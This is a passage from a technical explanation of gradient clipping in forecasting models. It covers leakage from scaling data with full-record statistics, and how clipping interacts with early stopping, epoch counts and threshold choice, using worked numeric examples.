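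Scaling the data can leak information even if c never changes. In the earlier example, average monthly sales jump from 100 to 130 after month 90. Dividing sales by 5, the standard deviation of the first 90 months, makes the jump 6 units. Dividing by about 13.9, the standard deviation of the whole record, makes it 2.2 units. With c = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the one-parameter model needs 50 updates to get within 5 sales of the new level under the first scaling and 22 under the second. Without clipping, it needs 18 under either. Using the whole record to scale the data would therefore make the clipped model appear to adapt more than twice as fast as it could have at the time.

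### Clipping and early stopping together

Early stopping can hide a clipped model's slower progress or make it worse, depending on how the forecaster uses it. Suppose the level shifts by 4, the training rows all come from the new level, and half of the stopping block comes from before the shift. The validation loss is lowest when the model is halfway between the two levels. Without clipping, the model comes closest to that point after 7 updates, when it is 1.9 from the new level. Clipping at c = 1 delays this to 20 updates, when the model is 2 from the new level. If training lasts long enough, early stopping restores almost the same model in both cases.

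Carrying the number of updates from one run to another is riskier. If the forecaster finds that 7 updates are best without clipping and then refits for 7 updates with c = 1, the gap is still 3.3. Even when the threshold stays at c = 1, 20 updates remove 88 percent of the gap after a shift of 1 but only half after a shift of 4. A number of epochs chosen in a calm fold can therefore be much too low for a volatile one.

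A short training limit can also distort the choice of threshold. If every run ends after 20 updates, a high threshold may score best just because the model learns faster, even though a low one might have protected it better from outliers in a longer run. Early stopping with a short patience has a similar effect when random batches make the validation loss noisy, because small clipped updates produce small improvements that are easy to miss.

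The forecaster can check for this by recording how many updates the software clips and rerunning the slowest folds with a higher training limit and longer patience. If the extra training removes most of the difference between thresholds, clipping had mainly slowed training. If a difference remains, the forecaster can try a larger batch or a higher threshold to see whether clipping is biasing the model.
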